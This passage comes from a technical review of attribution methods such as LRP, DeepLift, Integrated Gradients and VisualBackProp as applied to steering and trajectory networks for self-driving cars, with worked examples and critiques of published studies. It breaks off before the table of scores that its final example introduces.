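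LRP-γ instead favours positive contributions by setting zⱼₖ = aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺), where wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. According to Letzgus and colleagues, γ = 0 typically gives noisy maps, while a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, gives more robust maps that are closer to Shapley values in experiments.

LRP-αβ treats the two signs separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α × zⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ − β × zⱼₖ⁻ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁻) × Rₖ, with α − β = 1

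Here zⱼₖ⁺ and zⱼₖ⁻ are the positive and negative contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions receive no relevance, so a positive output yields a map with no negative scores. LRP-γ approaches the same map as γ grows.

| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 0.25 | 3.13 | −2.63 | 0.50 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
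| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All five rules explain the same command of 1, but the rule in the last row leaves out the pixel that steers the car left. This can be a useful simplification for a classifier, since a user who asks why the network predicted a dog may not care about evidence against that label. But a steering command usually balances contributions in both directions, and this rule removes the contributions in one direction.

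Straight roads are the extreme case. If the last line of the network were y = 2h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 3, the command would be 0 because two equal and opposite contributions cancel. The gradient times the input gives (3, −3), which shows both contributions. The α = 1, β = 0 rule gives (0, 0) because the relevance it distributes is zero. On a nearly straight road it distributes a tiny amount of relevance, but rescaling by the frame's maximum can still make the map look vivid.

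The constant ε in LRP-ε also has to be chosen carefully, because curvatures are small. With ε = 0.01 in the output layer, an output of 0.02 per metre loses a third of its relevance, and an output of 0.0001 loses about 99%. All pixels lose the same proportion at this layer, so rescaling the map hides the loss, but the loss still makes comparisons of strength between frames meaningless.

### When the methods give the same map

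For the worked network, LRP-0, DeepLift from a black baseline and the gradient times the input all give (5, −4). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain this by writing the methods in a common form. Each method multiplies the input, or its difference from the baseline, by a modified gradient in which a ratio replaces the slope of every nonlinear function f. For LRP-ε with a negligible ε, the ratio is f(z)/z, the function's output divided by its input. For DeepLift with the Rescale rule, it is (f(z) − f(z⁰))/(z − z⁰), where z⁰ is the function's input at the baseline.

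For a ReLU, f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. LRP-0 is therefore identical to the gradient times the input whenever ReLUs are the network's only nonlinear functions. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already proved this for piecewise linear functions. The identity holds for networks with biases only if the rule counts the biases among the contributions and assigns them a share of the relevance. DeepLift is equivalent to the other two methods only if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and its nonlinear functions return zero for zero.

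Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the effect of a bias with a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10), which starts to respond at x = 10. At x = 10.1, its output is 0.1, but the gradient times the input assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias. Just below the threshold, it assigns zero to both. DeepLift gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1. If x were the contrast of a faint lane line, the line could appear in the LRP-0 map in one frame and disappear in the next, even though the steering hardly changed.

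On a ReLU steering network, LRP-0 gives the same map as the gradient times the input, with the same saturation and noise. Agreement between the two maps is therefore not evidence that either is right. The γ and αβ rules differ from the gradient because they favour contributions of one sign.

The relation between DeepLift and Integrated Gradients is looser. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the Rescale rule as Integrated Gradients applied one layer at a time. In a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output, the two methods give the same scores because the inputs to the hidden neurons move in a straight line when the pixels do. In deeper networks, the hidden values follow curved paths and the scores can differ. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two methods on image classifiers and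 recommend DeepLift as a faster approximation. For a planner with forty outputs, DeepLift would need forty backward passes per frame instead of 4,000.

The approximation fails when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues use the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 1, but their formulation of DeepLift gives each input a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2. Recurrent networks contain such products, and so do the transformers in many current planners.

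Ancona and colleagues also proved a limit on all these methods. Ideally, the scores of any group of pixels would sum to the change in output from removing that group. In the worked network, removing x₁ lowers the command by 2, removing x₂ raises it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 1. The scores would have to be 2 and −4 and also sum to 1, which is impossible. Scores can always meet this condition only if the model behaves linearly. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found the gradient-based methods poor at predicting even the sign of an effect, which on a steering map indicates whether a pixel pushes the command left or right.

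### Commands with a negative sign

The car would drive the same way if the network's output were positive for left turns instead of right turns. The output in the worked example would then be −y = −3h₁ + h₂ = −1. A good attribution method should return the old scores with their signs reversed. LRP-0 does this, giving (−5, 4).

The α = 1, β = 0 rule gives (1, 0) for y, so the reversed map should be (−1, 0), but it is (−0.5, −0.5). The rule starts with a relevance of −1 and passes it only to neurons that contributed positively to the output. Here that is only h₂, which divides the −1 equally between its two inputs. The map therefore attributes the negative command to the pixels that feed h₂, even though h₂ pushed the output up, and h₁, which caused the turn, receives no relevance.

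The fault rarely shows in classification, because people usually ask about the highest-scoring class, and its score is usually positive. A steering network, however, outputs negative commands in about half of its bends. If a program applies the rule to every frame, its maps show what supported the turn when the car steers right, but what opposed the turn when it steers left.

LRP-γ has the same fault, but less predictably. With γ = 1, it gives (1.75, −0.75) for y and (2, −3) for −y, so both pixels keep their signs although the signs should flip. With γ = 0.5, the contributions to the output layer become −3 and +3, which sum to zero, so the rule divides by zero.

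One remedy is to negate the output whenever the command is negative. This means flipping the signs of the last layer's weights and bias, applying the rule to the resulting positive output, and then flipping the signs of the scores. This gives the correct scores, (−1, 0). Another remedy is to use LRP-0 for the output layer and the other rule only below it. Hidden ReLU neurons never have negative activations, so the problem arises only at the output. In the example, this combination gives (2, −1) for y and (−2, 1) for −y, and it also still shows the push to the left. For a trajectory, an analyst needs to check the sign of each coordinate being explained.

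LRP also implicitly uses a command of zero as its reference value. Letzgus and colleagues therefore discourage applying classification methods to regression models without adaptation. Zero has a natural meaning for steering, but for the forward position after five seconds it would mean a parked car. Using a more suitable reference value requires rebuilding the last layers of the network.

### LRP for transformers

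These rules are enough for PilotNet, which is a chain of convolutions and weighted sums. Many current planners contain transformers, which split their input into tokens, such as image patches, and use attention to pass information between them. In attention, the network computes a matching score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and multiplies values computed from the tokens by those weights.

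The softmax and the product of attention weights and values both cause difficulties in this step. The softmax returns equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output cannot be attributed to any input. The attention weights and the values both depend on the image, and DeepLift's scores stop adding up for products of this kind. A predecessor method from 2022 stopped the relevance at the softmax and sent all of it through the values. This explains what information the tokens passed on, but not why the network attended to those tokens.

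Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for both parts. For the product, their method splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ (input) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where the relevances on the right belong to the softmax outputs. The remainder goes to a hidden bias term. That remainder can be large. With inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight carries a relevance of 1, its input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the bias absorbs the other 0.76. The more firmly the network has settled on one token, the less relevance flows back to the reasons for that choice, which is saturation again.

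Functions of a single number, such as ReLU, pass on their relevance unchanged. For weighted sums, Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-ε in language models, where they see no noise, and LRP-γ in vision transformers, to reduce the noise that shattered gradients cause in the maps. A planner that processes camera images with a vision transformer would therefore need the γ rule, and anyone applying that rule at the output layer would need to account for the sign of the command.

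The AttnLRP paper reports that the method was more faithful than the alternatives in tests on language models and vision transformers, and that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass. It also reports that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, failed to remove the noise in large transformers. Results also depend on the implementation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them.

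LRP can in principle be applied to continuous outputs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an AttnLRP-style calculation on transformers that forecast numerical series. It ranks the inputs by their absolute relevance averaged over many samples, which discards the sign that would be needed for a steering map.

Published applications of AttnLRP to driving networks are hard to find, and there may be none. Recent work on driving transformers uses other methods. *TuringPAI* uses Integrated Gradients and notes that attribution maps are less explored for driving models that combine vision, language and action. Many studies read the attention weights directly, which requires no backward pass.

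Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested that shortcut on PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a list of surrounding objects and a map of the road instead of camera images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and recorded how much the planned speed or path changed. An object counted as relevant if removing it changed the speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They set these thresholds high because reordering the objects in the list can change the plan by nearly as much.

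They then compared three ways of combining the attention weights. None found all the relevant objects, and settings that found more of them also raised more false alarms. The last layer's weights, which are widely used in studies, did worst. Attention worked well on straight, single-lane roads and less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections. Since PlanT's inputs are objects, the result doesn't carry over directly to pixels. But it does remove the main argument for reading attention weights instead of using a method like AttnLRP, which is that the weights are already available.

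### VisualBackProp

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) designed *VisualBackProp* as a debugging tool that could run while the car was driving. They reasoned that deeper layers of a convolutional network contain less irrelevant information but have a lower resolution, so their algorithm combines the selectivity of the deep layers with the detail of the shallow ones.

It uses the feature maps, the grids of filter responses that the network has already computed to make its prediction. The steps are as follows:

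1. In each convolutional layer, average all feature maps after the ReLU, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the layer below it. This uses a deconvolution, a convolution run backwards, with the original filter size and step, all weights set to 1 and all biases to 0.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, point by point, by the averaged map of that lower layer.
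4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the mask has the size of the camera image.
5. Rescale the mask to the range from 0 to 1.

In PilotNet, the mask would grow in five steps from 1 by 18 to the full 66 by 200. A region stays bright only if every layer responded there. Each enlargement copies every value to the whole patch that its filter covered and adds the values where patches overlap. Pixels near the edge of the image lie under fewer patches, so they come out darker whatever they contain.

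VisualBackProp is fast because it needs no new pass through the network. On a laptop GPU, Bojarski and colleagues measured an average of 2.0 milliseconds per mask, against 24.6 for LRP. A camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so LRP would have used most of that time on this hardware.

#### What the algorithm leaves out

Bojarski and colleagues support the method with an analysis of how activation flows from a pixel to the last convolutional layer. Along each path through the network, they take the exact contribution to be a product of factors aw/(a + b), where a is a neuron's activation, b its bias and w the weight of the connection. They prove that VisualBackProp instead computes

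φ(X) = c × γ(X) × Σ (product of the activations a along each path from X)

where γ(X) is the value of pixel X, c a constant, and the sum covers all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. The weights have dropped out. The analysis treats the missing factor as minor when the filters are small, because few paths then start at any one pixel. But a weight also carries a sign, and a small filter with a negative weight still inhibits the neuron it feeds.

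The formula also ends at the last convolutional layer, so it uses neither the fully connected layers nor the steering command. For the worked network, with h₁ and h₂ as the last feature maps, it gives each pixel 1 + 2 = 3, or (1, 1) after rescaling. The mask is the same whether the output is y, −y or any other combination of h₁ and h₂, including one that ignores h₁. Replacing the weights of the fully connected layers with random numbers, as one of the sanity checks does, would therefore leave the mask unchanged.

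A VisualBackProp mask marks the parts of the image to which the convolutional layers responded strongly. If the network was trained only to predict steering commands, those parts are probably useful for steering in general. The mask does not show that they produced a particular command, so it cannot explain why the car turned left instead of right.

#### The comparison with LRP

Bojarski and colleagues compared VisualBackProp and LRP on steering networks, in one of the few tests of LRP on a driving regressor. They trained two networks to predict steering wheel angle on 190,000 greyscale images from the Udacity driving dataset and tested them on another 20,000. Each network had ten convolutional and three fully connected layers. They judged the two methods' masks by eye, noting that no standard measure of mask quality existed, and found them very similar.

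The similarity may be partly due to the settings Bojarski and colleagues chose. They used LRP-ε with ε = 100, a value taken from work on classifiers. If the neurons' inputs are much smaller than 100, every denominator in the rule is close to 100, so the division no longer adjusts to each neuron. A pixel's relevance is then proportional to a sum, over all paths to the output, of products of activations and weights. This is the VisualBackProp formula with the weights included and the paths extended to the output. The paper does not report the size of the activations, so this explanation is only a possibility. Repeating the comparison with a smaller ε would be an easy test.

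Other groups have adapted the approach to other network designs. *Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) applies it to a steering network that processes 15 video frames at a time and has a memory. The network also passes the features of each convolutional layer to the output by a separate shortcut. The original algorithm cannot represent these shortcuts, so a region that matters only to a shallow layer turns dark if a deeper layer does not respond to it. The network also takes its previous estimates of speed, torque and wheel angle as inputs, which an image mask does not score.

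## What attribution maps of driving networks have shown

Most published attribution maps of driving networks are examples that researchers chose and described in words. Lane markings, road edges and other vehicles stand out in many of them. A few studies also measure where the attribution lies, but they differ in network, method and output, so their numbers are hard to compare.

### VisualBackProp masks

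Bojarski and colleagues' 2017 paper on PilotNet shows VisualBackProp masks for three road scenes. On a road with painted lanes, the mask highlights the solid and dashed lines and the bases of the cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without painted lanes, it highlights the parked cars that mark the edge of the road. In the third scene, it highlights the grass at the roadside. In another picture, taken from the monitor in the test car, a partly hidden construction vehicle appears as a bright region. As far as the team knew, the training data included no such vehicle.

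Bojarski and colleagues conclude that PilotNet uses the same cues as a human driver. The most informative detail is that their masks leave out a crosswalk line, which a simple edge detector would have marked along with the lane lines. But the masks don't depend on the steering command, so the evidence linking them to steering comes from a separate experiment. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the command much more than shifting the background did. The researchers don't count how often the masks highlight lane lines, cars or something irrelevant.

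Chi and Mu's masks for their network with memory similarly highlight lane markings, nearby vehicles and, in one picture, the silhouette of a valley. The silhouette could help the network judge where the road leads, or it could be highlighted just because it is a strong edge against the sky. Their version of VisualBackProp adds each layer's averaged map back to the mask after the multiplication, so a region that activates only one layer can stay bright. This makes an irrelevant edge more likely to remain in the mask.

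The steering network in Kim and Canny's *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) has a built-in attention module. Kim and Canny treated the regions it selects as only potential influences until a second step had checked their causal effect on the steering. The explanations were more succinct after this check, which suggests that some of the attended regions had little effect.

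### Gradient maps and data augmentation

In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) computed plain gradient maps for steering networks they had trained on the Udacity dataset. They first trained the PilotNet architecture with three levels of data augmentation (adding artificially altered images to the training data).

| Augmentation | Changes to the images | Steering error (RMSE) | What the example map shows |
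|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Mirroring, cropping the sky | 0.09 | Lane markers |
| Moderate | Also small rotations, shifts and brightness changes | 0.10 | More of the lane markers, with more noise |
| Heavy | Rotations up to 30 degrees, large shadows, larger shifts and brightness changes | 0.19 | Almost nothing |

The network with heavy augmentation did little better than one that always predicts a steering angle of zero. Its nearly empty map is expected, because an output that hardly responds to the image has a gradient close to zero everywhere. Du and colleagues suggest that the noisier map in the second row could explain the slightly higher error, but a difference of 0.01 between two networks is too small to support this.

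Du and colleagues' second network processes short video clips. For one clip, the highlighted regions changed from frame to frame but overall clustered around road markers, other vehicles and the vehicles' shadows. The researchers infer that the network may use the car in front as a guide. All the frames in a clip are inputs to the same prediction, so the changes between frames do not show that the maps for successive commands differ.

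The third network was a ResNet50, a deep residual network pretrained on photographs. It predicted steering best of all, but its map matched Du and colleagues' expectations poorly, so at least in this example, a sensible-looking map was not a sign of a more accurate network. The map highlighted some road markers, but also regularly spaced blotches, which Du and colleagues suspect are artefacts of the pretrained residual network. Convolutions that move several pixels at a time can produce such patterns, because the gradient reaches some pixels by more routes than others.

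In their 2020 survey, Tampuu and colleagues found "no notable application" of gradient-based methods in end-to-end driving, although these methods were popular elsewhere. Researchers have since applied LRP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to networks that output steering or a trajectory.

### LRP maps and drivers' gaze

Hwu, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction*, compared LRP maps with where human drivers looked. They used 56,266 frames, more than any other study of this kind. The frames came from the DR(eye)VE dataset, which combines dashcam video with recordings from eye-tracking glasses worn by drivers on real roads.

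Their network is based on VGG16, an older image classifier. They replaced its output layer with one that averages each of the 512 final feature maps to a single number and computes a steering output and a speed output from these averages. Because the dataset had no steering commands, they estimated the car's turning and forward motion from the video.

They computed LRP maps for three versions of this network. The first had random weights throughout. The second had VGG16 weights from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a new, untrained output layer. For the third, they trained that layer to predict steering and speed. They also included two methods that do not explain a driving network: spectral residual, which finds unusual regions from image frequencies alone, and DeepGaze II, which predicts where people look when they view pictures freely.

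The table gives the median cosine similarity between each type of map and the drivers' gaze. Cosine similarity is 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap.

| Map | Similarity to gaze |
|---|---|
| Spectral residual | 0.0062 |
| LRP, random weights | 0.0091 |
| LRP, ImageNet weights | 0.0111 |
| LRP, trained for driving | 0.0133 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.0133 |

The LRP maps became more similar to gaze as the network became more specialised for driving. Of the three versions, only the driving one produced maps that matched gaze better, by about 3%, when the driver was attentive than when inattentive. Hwu and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but with so many frames even a tiny difference can be significant.

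The scores are surprisingly low. If a gaze spot fills 1% of the frame, a uniform grey image has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it, more than seven times the best score in the table. DeepGaze II's low score is especially hard to explain because it is designed to predict gaze. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than their scores.

The values reported for a second measure, rank correlation, are not usable evidence for either side, because they lie between about 800 and 1,600 and a rank correlation cannot exceed 1. If they were valid, they would contradict even the order given by the first measure, since the network with random weights scores higher than the one trained for driving.

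Hwu and colleagues describe the LRP maps as "far more diffuse" than the others. In their example, the map for a network with random weights consists of evenly distributed outlines. Since diffuse outlines can appear without any learning, finding them in a driving network's map is not evidence that the network uses all those edges to steer.

Training for driving changed the maps. In one scene, a driver waits at an intersection and looks at a traffic light. The light is almost invisible in the ImageNet map but stands out in the driving map. To test whether this was typical, Hwu and colleagues used an object detector to draw boxes around objects in all the frames and measured the proportion of each map inside the boxes. On average, the maps emphasised traffic lights and vehicles more after training for driving, though the differences were very small. For a highway scene, they subtracted the ImageNet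 map from the driving map, and the result emphasised painted lines and road boundaries.

The two networks differ only in their output layer, which has 1,026 trainable parameters, so the subtraction removes much of VGG16's general response to objects and edges from the map. But the design also limits how far the results apply to PilotNet. Averaging each feature map gives every position in the final grid the same weight, whereas PilotNet's fully connected layers can treat the left and right sides of the road differently. Some of the spread in the LRP maps may come from this averaging.

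Hwu and colleagues also rescaled the estimated steering to a range from 0 to 1. LRP explains the output relative to zero, which on this scale is the sharpest turn to one side, not driving straight. They do not report which LRP rule they used or whether the maps explain the steering or the speed. If the maps explain the speed, the emphasis on traffic lights makes sense, because a red light stops a car without changing its direction.

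### LRP on a world model

Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024) also compared LRP maps with human attention in *On the Road to Clarity*, but they used a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, rather than a network that steers. They intend the model for a driver assistance system that warns of dangerous pedestrian behaviour. One part of it compresses a pedestrian's view of the street into 50 numbers. A second part, a recurrent network, uses these numbers and the pedestrian's movements to predict the 50 numbers for the next view.

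Standard LRP starts from the value of the output, but Roshdi and colleagues give each of the 50 predicted numbers a relevance of 1, whatever its value, so the scores do not add up to anything the network predicted. They pass this relevance back to the 50 input numbers, then alter each input number in turn and assign its relevance to the image regions that change most. Part of each map therefore comes from the altered images instead of LRP.

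The maps had an average correlation of 0.46 with driver attention over a simulated street crossing of 400 frames. Their average normalised scanpath saliency was 0.53, where 0 is chance level. This measure is the number of standard deviations by which a map's values at the attended places exceed the map's mean.

These scores are moderate, and the reference maps are weak evidence of human attention. The maps come from a model that predicts where drivers look, but the images show a pedestrian's view, a drawback that Roshdi and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers do not give a score for a map with just a bright spot in the middle of the image. Such a map might score well, since Hwu and colleagues noticed that drivers looked towards the centre of the view in many uneventful frames.

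The maps were more useful for examining an error. When the researchers altered the compressed input to add a car, the network predicted a cyclist in its place. The relevance map marked that region even before the car became visible in the decoded image. This helped them find the input that triggered the error, but this is only one case.

### Attribution by object class and side of the road

A pixel map is easier to measure when its scores are added up over objects or regions. *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, distinguishes between pixel-level and object-level explanations of driving networks.

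Chalom (2024) developed GradSUM in *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*. GradSUM sums attribution scores by semantic class, such as road or vehicle. The scores come from Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map of a convolutional layer by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps. Segmentation maps, which label every pixel with its class, define the regions over which GradSUM sums the scores. GradSUM gives a profile of the network for each training epoch (one pass through the training data), so an engineer can follow how it changes during training.

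Chalom trained six networks to predict a steering angle from one front camera and found that three of them had learned meaningful information about the scene. Two of the six were deliberately simple controls, which performed well on the training data but poorly on other data. Their overall activation percentages were close to zero, which revealed a weakness that their training error did not show.

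Such comparisons are harder to interpret on steering networks for two reasons. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so for a signed command it keeps only the regions that push the steering in one direction. A low total could mean that most regions push the other way. Sums by class also depend on area, so a diffuse map gives the road a large share because the road fills much of the image.

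*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attribution fell on each side of the road. The researchers wanted to adapt steering networks from American traffic, which keeps right, to Australian traffic, which keeps left. They trained PilotNet and a ResNet on either original or mirrored American images, with and without further training (fine-tuning) on Australian images. The Australian data were 30,000 highway frames from Queensland.

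The researchers computed Integrated Gradients maps for a random subset of the test images. They used an edge detector to find the lane lines, which divided each image into left, centre and right parts. They excluded the sky, trees and surrounding objects, then averaged the share of attribution in each part. The paper does not give the size of the subset or the baseline.

| Network | Training | Mean squared error | Left | Centre | Right |
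|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | American | 343.59 | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| | Mirrored American | 930.03 | 75.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% |
| | American, then Australian | 4.17 | 41.2% | 48.5% | 10.3% |
| | Mirrored, then Australian | 3.51 | 53.4% | 27.0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet | American | 359.57 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 51.8% |
| | Mirrored American | 824.27 | 64.9% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| | American, then Australian | 4.18 | 44.0% | 27.1% | 28.9% |
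| | Mirrored, then Australian | 3.88 | 52.2% | 27.9% | 19.9% |

Fine-tuning the American networks on Australian roads raised the share of attribution on the left from 25% to 41% in PilotNet and from 16% to 44% in the ResNet. This is the clearest measured evidence that maps of a steering network change with what the network has learned. Differences in region size cannot explain the shift, because the images and regions were the same for every network.

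Mehraban and colleagues treat a strong focus on the left as a sign of successful adaptation. Their own table is evidence against this, because PilotNet had its highest left share after training on mirrored images alone, when its steering was worst. They explain that this network leaned too far to the left and that the best network had a proper balance, but they identified this balance only after seeing the errors. The two architectures also reached it differently. In PilotNet, training on mirrored images before fine-tuning moved attribution from the centre to both sides, while in the ResNet it mainly moved attribution from right to left.

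The networks trained only on mirrored images may have steered poorly because the steering angles were not reversed along with the images. This would be a simpler explanation than the one Mehraban and colleagues give, which is that road signs and other features look wrong when reversed. They describe mirroring the images but do not mention reversing the sign of the angles. If the angles kept their original sign, the networks would have learned to steer left in right-hand bends, which would fit the negative relation between predicted and actual angles (slopes of about −0.5 in both architectures). A map of absolute attribution scores would not reveal this error.

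### Road users in a planner's maps

The newest maps come from *TuringPAI*, a paper on a planner by the car maker XPeng. The network takes four successive frames from seven cameras and plans the next six seconds of driving as 72 waypoints. The developers computed Integrated Gradients maps of the planned trajectory for all seven views and show two scenes, both left turns. In the daytime scene, the maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near a crossing. In the night scene, they highlight the traffic signal and the rear wheel or tail lights of the vehicle ahead.

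These two scenes show that maps of driving networks can highlight other road users and not only the road surface, but they don't show how often this happens. A planner has good reason to respond to cyclists and signals during a turn through traffic, and the map for an empty highway could look quite different. The developers present the maps as a qualitative analysis and did not measure how much attribution falls on each object.

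The developers also note weaker responses in the darker surroundings of the night scene. If they used a black baseline, some of this contrast may come from the baseline instead of the network.

The developers compared two versions of the planner. One passes all its image tokens to the language model. The other first condenses the tokens from all four frames into a set about 30% the size of a single frame's. The two versions' average and final position errors differ by no more than 1.2%. Their maps highlight broadly the same objects, but those of the condensed version tend to be more concentrated, with weaker responses on sky, buildings and vegetation. The pattern varies between cameras. If it holds more widely, a more diffuse map would not necessarily reflect a difference in driving behaviour.

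### Recurring findings and gaps

| Study | Output | Method | Evidence on the content of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojarski and colleagues | Inverse turning radius | VisualBackProp | Example scenes |
| Chi and Mu | Steering | VisualBackProp variant | Example scenes |
| Du and colleagues | Steering angle | Gradient | Example scenes |
| Hwu and colleagues | Steering and speed | LRP | Similarity to gaze and share on objects, 56,266 frames |
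| Roshdi and colleagues | A pedestrian's next view | LRP variant | Similarity to predicted attention, 400 frames |
| Chalom | Steering angle | Grad-CAM | Sums by object class, six networks |
| Mehraban and colleagues | Steering angle | Integrated Gradients | Shares by side of the road |
| *TuringPAI* | Trajectory | Integrated Gradients | Example scenes |

Maps from four separate groups, made with VisualBackProp, plain gradients and LRP, highlight lane markings or road edges. Maps from the same studies and from the XPeng planner also highlight other vehicles. Because this pattern appears across methods, it is unlikely to be the product of a single algorithm. But most of the evidence is selected pictures, and lane lines and cars have strong edges, which can stand out in a map even if the network has random weights.

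Traffic lights stand out only in the maps of networks whose output includes speed, as one would expect if the maps reflect the task. With only two such studies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The anecdotes about the construction vehicle, the valley silhouette and the cyclist show that a map can highlight such objects, but not how often this happens.

No published study appears to apply Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LRP to the same steering network. The closest is the comparison of VisualBackProp and LRP on the Udacity networks, which the researchers judged by eye. When an Integrated Gradients map highlights a cyclist and an LRP map shows diffuse outlines, the difference could therefore come from the method, the network, the scene or how the researchers displayed the scores.

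DeepLift is missing from the table. Its nearest use is in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses DeepLift scores while training an image-based control policy to help it transfer from simulation to the real world. The paper notes that Integrated Gradients can require more computation because of its path calculation, which matters when training requires frequent attributions. It uses the DeepLift scores to improve the policy, so it does not supply the missing maps of steering networks.

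None of these studies measures how similar a network's maps are for different frames or different commands. Mehraban and colleagues average their maps over many images, which removes the variation between them. Hwu and colleagues found that many of the video frames were very similar, so some repetition in the maps would be unsurprising. A useful test would compare maps from frames that look alike but lead to different commands.

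The studies also lack a common measure of how diffuse a map is. Hwu and colleagues and the XPeng developers both judged this by eye. One simple measure would be the smallest share of pixels that account for half of the total absolute attribution. A uniform map would score 50%, while a map concentrated on two thin lane lines would score at most a few per cent.

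## Why steering and trajectory outputs give diffuse maps

Regression networks lack the decision boundary that gives a classifier's maps a natural reference value. Letzgus and colleagues argue that this makes choosing a reference a problem in its own right. Explaining a regression output relative to zero, as LRP does by default, distributes the entire output over the map, so anything in the input that supports part of that output can receive a share.

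They illustrate this with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100 and the other 900, and the item sells for the higher price. Against a reference of 0, both bidders deserve credit because either would have bought the item, and their Shapley values are 650 and 450. If the seller values the item at 1,000 and will not accept less, the scores instead explain why the price is 100 above that, and they become 100 and 0 because the second bidder would not have bought the item.

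Attribution can spread out this way when the baseline is zero, but it doesn't have to. With a baseline of two zero bids, Integrated Gradients attributes all 1,100 to the first bidder, just as it attributed the full score to one of two lane lines.

Turning the price into a class, such as "above 1,000", would supply a boundary, but the explanation would no longer be in units of price. The functions P, P²/1000 and tanh(P − 1000) + 1000 all cross 1,000 at P = 1,000, so they give the same class, yet at P = 1,100 they exceed 1,000 by 100, 210 and 1. Similarly, a map for the class "turn right" does not show how much curvature each region contributes.

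In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) demonstrated the effect on a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a 10,512-pixel map of one simulated year. The network predicted 15.4°C for 2022, and they explained this prediction using Integrated Gradients with each of four baselines.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Change to explain | Regions that stand out |
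|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, above all the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and the two oceans |

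With the zero baseline, the heat of the tropics dominates the map, and the Himalayas receive little attribution even though they help distinguish 2022 from the nineteenth century. The last row shows that a more realistic reference does not always produce a compact map.

The maps also did not show every difference between the two years. The tropical Pacific was in a clearly different state in 2025, but the map does not highlight it, presumably because the network had learned to ignore this natural variation. This is mildly encouraging for using a straight-road frame as a baseline, since a parked van in that frame need not appear in the map if the network ignores it. But the temperature network has only thirteen hidden neurons and is almost linear, so the same may not hold for a deep steering network.

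### Large quantities and cancelling contributions

Forward position is the driving output that most resembles a temperature. Suppose a planner places the car 75 metres ahead after five seconds on an open road, but only 60 metres ahead when there is a cyclist in front. Explaining the 60-metre plan relative to zero attributes +75 metres to the open road and −15 metres to the cyclist, so five sixths of the absolute attribution lies on the road. Explaining it relative to the 75-metre plan attributes the whole change of −15 metres to the cyclist.

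A real planner probably predicts much of the 75 metres from the car's current speed, and holding the ego state fixed keeps that part out of the pixel map.

Steering is different, because a command of zero already means driving straight. There is no large irrelevant quantity to subtract, so a diffuse steering map needs another explanation. Cancellation is a good candidate. Consider an invented network with the command

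y = 2a − 2b + 0.1c

where a is the strength of the left lane marking, b that of the right marking and c that of the road texture. Positive commands are to the right, so each marking pushes the car away from itself. The table gives the scores of a, b and c for three frames.

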